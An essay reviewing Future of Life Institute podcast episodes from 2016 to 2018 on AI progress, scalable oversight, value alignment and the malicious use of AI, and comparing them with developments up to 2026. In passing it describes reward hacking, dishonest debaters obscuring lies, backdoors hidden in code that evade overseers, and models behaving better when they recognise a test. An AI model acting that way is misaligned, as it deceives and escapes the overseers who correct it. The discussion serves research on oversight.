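They also discussed two social problems. Finn feared that people would put fake videos into the news and that the public would believe them, which Conn called "some of the scariest stuff I've seen". On fairness, Finn said that a self-driving car trained in mostly white neighbourhoods would be worse at recognising pedestrians of colour. When Mallah asked why the remedies were controversial, she said that researchers hadn't agreed on what "fair" means. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had proved in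 *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that several reasonable definitions can't all hold at once, except in special cases, so someone has to choose among them before a system can be trained to be fair.

### 2018: doubts about "breakthroughs"

In January 2019 the Future of Life Institute released *AI Breakthroughs and Challenges in 2018 with David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy*, an hour-long episode in which the two guests review the year. FLI had just held a conference on AGI in Puerto Rico. Kumar (2019), in *FLI January, 2019 Newsletter*, describes the conference as a chance to "look further ahead". Speakers at the White House had been reluctant to look further ahead in 2016.

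According to the Future of Life Institute show notes, the two guests thought that talk of "breakthroughs" can mislead and that 2018 may have brought more progress than it seemed. Two years earlier, Mallah had given one reason to doubt such talk, saying that progress inside the field is fairly steady and that the public sees a breakthrough only when a machine beats a human or passes some other milestone that the press reports.

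The list of advances included DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It also included two robotics projects that addressed the shortage of real-world practice that Finn had described. Google trained QT-Opt to grasp objects using about 580,000 attempts by real robots. OpenAI trained Dactyl, a robot hand, only in simulations, which it varied so widely that the skill carried over to the real hand. The guests also discussed fake videos, Europe's new data protection law and Google Duplex, an assistant that sounded human on the phone.

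### Supervising work that people can't check

Learning from preferences works when a person can tell which of two clips is better, but nobody can compare two transport plans for a city or two long pieces of software at a glance. Three papers on the 2018 episode's list propose ways to address this problem, and Krueger co-wrote one of them.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei describe amplification in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018). Suppose a city must choose between two bus networks, and an official has an AI assistant that can answer only simple questions.

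1. The official splits the problem into smaller questions, such as what each network would cost and how many people live near its stops.
2. Copies of the assistant answer these, and the official combines the answers into a judgment better than the assistant could have reached alone.
3. The assistant trains to give that combined judgment directly.
4. The official starts again with the improved assistant, which can now handle harder pieces.

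Mallah had pointed out amplification's resemblance to AlphaZero in the previous review. AlphaZero's search improves on its neural network's quick guesses, and the network then learns to predict what the search would find. AlphaZero can also check itself against who won, but amplification has no outside score, so it depends on whether people can divide hard questions into easy ones without small errors building up. The paper's experiments don't test this, because a program does the dividing. They use five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. Amplification learned to solve these about as well as ordinary training with the right answers supplied, though it was modestly slower.

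*AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, proposes having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which was more truthful and useful. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to research every destination, because each system has a reason to raise the strongest objections to the other's answer. Irving and his coauthors hope that lying in these debates is harder than refuting a lie.

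A mathematical argument supports that hope. A judge with limited time who hears a single argument can settle problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a far larger class. But perfect debaters are a big assumption, and human judges have biases that the theorem doesn't account for.

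The judge in the experiment was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, while the two debaters saw the whole image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

So a judge can learn more from pixels that opponents choose than from pixels chosen at random. But the debaters could only choose which pixels to show, not lie about them. The judge was a program, so the result isn't evidence of how people respond to clever rhetoric. Play Podcasts listed why AI safety needs social scientists among the topics of Irving's March 2019 appearance on FLI's other podcast.

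Krueger wrote *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018) with Jan Leike and others at DeepMind. They propose training a model on a user's feedback to predict what the user would approve of, then training an agent to score well on that model. For tasks the user can't judge, the user first trains simpler agents to help evaluate the results. Someone who wants a fantasy novel, for example, would find it impractical to read and rate thousands of drafts, but could use one agent to summarise the plot and another to assess the prose. The approach assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues discuss several ways it could fail, including reward hacking, since an agent may find outputs that the model scores too highly.

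Simple reward modeling became a standard way to train chatbots after OpenAI used it in 2022 to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Progress has been slower on helping people judge what they couldn't judge alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), language models debated questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% without a debate. However, those judges lacked information more than ability. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) found that when judge and debaters had the same information, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

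Theorists have also found a serious problem with the idea that lies are easy to refute. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many plausible steps that no one can find a wrong one in reasonable time, even though at least one must be wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give rules under which an honest debater can still win, but the proof assumes the answer isn't too sensitive to small errors. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a weaker system would successfully oversee one rated 400 Elo points higher, a gap at which the stronger chess player would win about ten games in eleven. The estimate is 52% for debate and about 10% for spotting a backdoor hidden in code. These estimates come from games between language models, so the exact figures matter less than how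 quickly oversight gets worse as the gap widens.

### What other researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a larger sample of the field than Conn's five guests. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, or by about 2061. Nearly half the respondents (48%) wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. Conn's guests were therefore less unusual in caring about safety than the White House meetings might have suggested.

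The dates are less reliable. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, respondents put the 50% chance about 120 years away, although the two questions are nearly the same. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the survey with almost identical questions and got 2060 for human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 respondents a year later and got 2047. The forecast had barely changed in six years before moving 13 years earlier in a single year, around the time ChatGPT came out. The question about occupations still gave 2116, 69 years later than the date for human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

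AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Forecasts from a separate panel have moved in the same direction as the earlier surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months before.

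### The guests' forecasts in late 2026

In the first two reviews, nobody gave a date for human-level AI, and the guests mostly made forecasts for the next year or two. Some of those forecasts were accurate. In January 2017, DeepMind's speech generator WaveNet needed about two minutes to produce one second of audio, and Goodfellow expected a version fast enough for conversation within a year or two. Google added one to Google Assistant that October.

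He also hoped that Universe would produce agents able to use a web browser within the year. OpenAI abandoned the platform, and agents that could operate a computer reached the public only in 2024 and 2025. They were built on language models trained on an enormous range of text. He was right about the value of training one system on many things, but the variety came from text rather than from Universe.

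His hope that AI would become "more democratic" has fared worse. He reasoned that once systems could learn from a few examples, they would no longer strictly need giant data sets, and large companies would lose much of their advantage. Language models can learn a new task from a few examples, but only after training on vast amounts of data, which few companies can afford.

The biggest miss in these reviews was *Attention Is All You Need*, which researchers at Google published in June 2017. It introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but neither Mallah nor Finn mentioned it in their review of that year. The list for the 2018 episode did include it, along with OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, which found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months. Those two papers contained much of what the next advances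 relied on, and OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 two weeks after the episode. The 2017 omission supports the guests' doubts about "breakthroughs", since even specialists can miss one in the year it happens.

Automated machine learning has gone much further than the guests suggested. In 2016 and 2017 it meant adjusting settings and designing networks for certain problems. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI systems will be good enough at research for a company to prefer them to its entire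 human research staff. Before METR's estimate, the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

Forecasters have lately tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and Todd includes his own forecasts among the failures. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Eighteen months is a short record, though, and a forecaster who responds by making every predicted date earlier could overshoot.

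## Argument and expert forecast: value alignment and malicious use, 2018

In Conn's annual reviews, her guests discussed a year of results. In February and March 2018 she turned to questions that results couldn't settle. Her February guests had to rely on argument to discuss which values an AI system should have. The March episode was about a forecast, developed from a meeting of experts, of how people might use AI to cause harm.

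### What value alignment covers

In the Future of Life Institute transcript for February, Lucas Perry defined value alignment broadly, as bringing a system's goals, intentions, actions and decisions into line with what people consider good. He divided the work into three parts. The technical part is getting a system to do what people want, which includes preventing reward hacking. The ethical part is working out what is worth wanting and whether moral questions have true answers. The governance part is creating policies and international agreements that give people time for the technical and ethical work. Perry thought the first to build AGI could gain so much that developers would be tempted to cut safety work. He distinguished value alignment from "AI ethics", which he took to be about particular applications over the next ten years or so.

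Meia Chita-Tegmark, a social psychologist, also considered a narrower definition of alignment as getting a system to adopt your own goals and values. She thought this wasn't enough, because people often know what they value and still fail to act on it. She wanted AI to help them become "what we should be, not just what we are". This aim is attractive, but it conflicts with simply doing as people ask. An assistant that helps someone stop smoking may have to refuse a request for cigarettes, and she didn't say when it should.

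Both guests had helped organise a workshop on the subject in Long Beach, California, in December 2017. FLI ran it with the Berggruen Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and invited philosophers, psychologists and political scientists as well as technical researchers. Perry reported that the participants couldn't agree even on the minimal conditions for deploying AGI safely, but he didn't say which conditions they had proposed or where they disagreed.

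Chita-Tegmark remembered a roboticist saying, "I really want you ethics people to just tell me what to implement". The ethicists wanted the engineers to explain what ethical problems they thought they had. The roboticist's request could only work if ethicists had an agreed answer to program, and the argument over what counts as fair had already shown that they didn't.

The guests mostly proposed ways to get these groups to talk. Perry, Jessica Cussins and Richard Mallah had mapped the field as a branching tree of concepts under his three headings, so that a philosopher could look up what the engineers were doing and vice versa. Chita-Tegmark and a friend had looked for interdisciplinary university courses on AI's effects on society and found about five or six worldwide.

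### Can a machine learn what people want?

Chita-Tegmark objected to the idea that an AI could just learn our preferences. She doubted that we can convey the right information about them, because we may not have access to our own preferences and we have trouble choosing between competing ones.

She used inverse reinforcement learning as her example, but described it as a system getting its reward from a person's approval instead of from achieving a goal. That is closer to learning from human feedback, the method that taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning. It starts with what a person does in each situation and finds a reward function that this behaviour maximises, so it doesn't need anyone's approval.

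The difficulty is that one behaviour fits many reward functions. Suppose Ana can have tea or coffee each morning, and always takes tea.

| How Ana chooses | Value of tea to her | Value of coffee to her |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the drink she values more | 1 | 0 |
| Takes tea out of habit, whatever she values | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the drink she values less | −1 | 0 |

Every row predicts tea every morning. If Ana takes what she values more, a robot making her breakfast should bring tea, but if she takes what she values less, it should bring coffee. Watching her for another year wouldn't help. (Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If tea were worth 10 to her and coffee 3, the robot would still bring tea.)

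The usual solution is to assume that people choose what they value most, perhaps with some random mistakes. But real people make systematic mistakes, so researchers want to infer both people's values and their way of choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that observing behaviour isn't enough to do this. They call the way of choosing a planner, *p*, which turns a reward function *R* into behaviour π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them. This is easy to prove, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is, as in Ana's habit.

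Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the machine can predict exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data wouldn't solve the problem. Asking Ana what she wants wouldn't solve it either, since her answers are more behaviour to interpret. They apply a theorem by Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna (Conn's guest the following month) and others to show that the machine could do very badly. Whatever it does, there is a reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the greatest possible.

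Scientists normally prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it, and find that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help. Any full explanation of Ana's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it. Adding the claim that she values nothing makes the explanation barely longer, so it is still about as short as an explanation can be.

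A realistic explanation, by contrast, has to spell out her biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include such differences. The two researchers argue from cases like this that the realistic explanation is longer than the empty one, though they don't prove it.

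They do prove that you can't use simplicity to tell a reward function from its exact opposite, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. If you reverse both what someone values and how they choose, the predicted behaviour stays the same. In symbols, if *p*(*R*) = π then (−*p*)(−*R*) = π. The reversed explanation needs only a few extra symbols, so it is nearly as simple as the original.

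This supports Chita-Tegmark's conclusion that a machine can't just learn our preferences, but for a different reason. She blamed people's poor self-knowledge, while this problem would remain even if Ana were perfectly rational, because the robot couldn't tell that she was by watching her. The paper also gives evidence closer to Chita-Tegmark's point. People report different values when the order of the questions changes, and some change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

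People still judge one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour, which they can't have got from observation alone. A machine would need some too. Reward modeling already assumes that people usually pick the clip they like better. Somebody has to decide which assumptions to build in, and Chita-Tegmark was right that psychologists should help.

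### Moral facts and human control

Conn asked both guests whether value alignment could ever be fully solved. Perry said that alignment has an end point if there are objective moral facts, but is an ongoing process if morality is only a product of our history and preferences. He thought the technical and governance parts could be solved in principle, because nothing in physics, computer science or game theory rules that out.

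Perry's answer relies too heavily on moral facts. People could know that there is an objective good and still not know what it is, which would leave the roboticist from Long Beach no better off. They could also agree on a fair way to settle their differences without believing in moral facts. On Chita-Tegmark's narrower definition, the question matters little, because a system can adopt its user's goals whether or not those goals are truly good. Either way, she thought people would have to keep improving their moral competence, perhaps with AI's help, because each increase in machine intelligence makes the problem bigger.

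If people need that help, Paula Boddington's doubt about permanent human control applies. Perry and Chita-Tegmark agreed that human control would matter little once machines were more compassionate and less biased than people. They also agreed that people shouldn't give up control of a system before testing it properly.

Perry's next example raises a difficulty for the view they shared. He said that people once considered slavery normal, and that future generations may find us just as monstrous for things we can't see are wrong. A machine with better morals than ours would therefore disagree with us about some of those things, but so might a machine with bad morals, and we would have to tell them apart using the judgment Perry considered unreliable. Tests can't fully make up for this, especially now that some models behave better when they recognise a test. The period in which Chita-Tegmark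 wanted to keep control could therefore be very long.

### What the guests feared

The worst outcome Perry could think of was an s-risk, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. If consciousness depends on how a system processes information and not on what it is made of, software could suffer. A misaligned superintelligence might run vast numbers of simulations that suffer because they were useful for some other purpose, without anyone intending the suffering. If they ran at a thousand times human speed, an hour would contain about six weeks of experience. Perry said it wasn't clear how likely this was. His argument starts from a claim about consciousness that nobody knows how to test, so the case for taking the risk seriously rests mainly on how bad the outcome would be.

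He was more definite about a race towards AGI. Countries had found it hard to give up nuclear weapons, and he expected an AGI race to be just as hard to stop. He wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and some real international coordination before such a race began.

Chita-Tegmark feared that intelligence might be too easy to create. She thought evolution probably took a long time to produce it because evolution also had to limit energy use and body size. She kept asking the physicist Max Tegmark, FLI's president, whether anything in the laws of physics might make intelligence difficult to create, and he kept telling her no. His answer implies that AGI is possible, but not that it will come quickly. Progress since then has been fast enough to justify her worry.

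She took some comfort from Stuart Russell's example of aliens who send a message that they will arrive in 50 years. People couldn't change what the aliens were like, she said, but they are making AI themselves and can still decide what it will be. Perry hoped that if they got it right, "the next billion years can be super amazing".

### Harm on purpose

Most of Conn's guests talked about accidents, but on 30 March 2018 she spoke to Krakovna and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, about people who deliberately use AI to do harm. FLI framed the 58-minute episode around whether such use is inevitable. Its show notes include spear phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim), why machine learning systems are so easy to fool, and why AI is still worth developing. Conn and her guests also discussed the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political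 consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

The main subject was a report Avin had co-written, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018). It leaves out accidents and covers only cases where someone uses AI, or breaks into an AI system, to undermine another's security. In one of its invented scenarios, an assassin hides a bomb in an office cleaning robot. The robot joins a ministry's own machines and sweeps the corridors until it recognises the finance minister, then drives up to her and explodes. Unlike Amodei's cleaning robot, which harms people by failing to do what its owner wants, this one does what the assassin intends.

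A technical solution to alignment in the narrow sense would therefore not stop the assassin, and might even provide a more reliable weapon. Only Perry's broader definition, which includes ethics and governance, covers this case. Still, some research helps with both kinds of harm. A few altered pixels can make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, so making its vision more robust protects against vandalism as well as mistakes on unfamiliar streets.

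### How the experts made their forecast

The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, which Avin chaired with Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute. Participants included Krakovna, Dario Amodei, Roman Yampolskiy, and specialists in cybersecurity and drones. On the first day they heard background talks, then split into groups to imagine attacks and possible defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and practical. Brundage and Avin led the drafting, did further research and sent a draft to all participants. Avin presented the findings in a talk shortly before publication.

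Brundage and colleagues limited themselves to technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, or by about early 2023. Their report offers informed opinion that can't be scored precisely as a forecast, because it contains no probabilities of its own for particular attacks. They warn that the scenarios aren't definitive predictions and that many disagreements remained among the 26 authors. The workshop also followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so readers can't trace a prediction to the person who made it.

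The forecast covers three domains:

- **Digital security.** AI removes a trade-off that limits attackers. Spear phishing works better than mass emails, but someone has to research each victim. If software does the research, criminals can send personal messages to everyone. Researchers at the security firm ZeroFox had already built a program that wrote tailored tweets and got many people to click on its links.
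- **Physical security.** Autonomous drones and robots let a few people carry out attacks that used to need many. Brundage and colleagues expected attack to outpace defence here, because the means of attack are spreading while defences such as radar and nets are expensive and protect only a few sites.
- **Political security.** States can use AI to search through surveillance data that was previously too costly to analyse, and anyone can use it for personalised propaganda or fake video. Face-swapped pornographic videos, or "deepfakes", appeared online while the authors were writing.

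"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" makes four main recommendations, all modest. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should consider how others might misuse their work and warn the people it could affect. The field should borrow good practices from areas such as computer security, including "red teaming", in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The discussion should also include more kinds of people.

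Brundage and colleagues raised a more controversial question in their suggestions for research, which was whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results. They didn't settle it, but they suggested assessing the risks of some work before publication, or letting customers use a system through a central provider without access to its technical details. They also warned against copying governments' export controls on encryption, which they considered an example of poor regulation.

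### The digital forecast in 2026

By February 2018, no publicly documented attack had used AI in this way, although 62% of respondents to a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, had expected one within a year. Brundage and colleagues expected such attacks soon, and thought that without preparation AI would increase the number, scale and diversity of attacks.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since found much of what they expected. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had observed the rise since September, and that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent while cutting their costs. The forecast was right that AI would lower the cost of the labour that attacks require. Its timing is harder to judge. The rise came more than three years after the five-year window closed, but we can't tell from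 the NCSC's finding when the first AI-driven attacks occurred.

The forecast of new kinds of attack has less support. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new, and that the tools gave attackers no capability they couldn't already get. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had made the same point three weeks earlier. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that Horne blamed flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to change the speed and scale of attacks but probably not the attackers' goals.

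One of the 2018 scenarios resembles this picture. In it, AI finds flaws in software, and large companies use it to strengthen their systems. A year or two later, criminals adopt the same methods and attack older phones and laptops that nobody has updated. By November 2026, big suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC was worried about organisations that neglected the basics.

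Two of the remedies look weaker than they did in 2018. Attackers were using software that security experts had designed for red teaming, one of the recommended defences. They ran it on cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers, which gets around the idea of keeping powerful systems with a central provider. Red teaming and restricted access can still help, but these facts illustrate why the 2018 authors doubted that limiting access to code would be enough.

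These findings concern only the digital domain and may soon be out of date. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which followed in December 2026, warns that progress in the most advanced models has changed the risks for every organisation.
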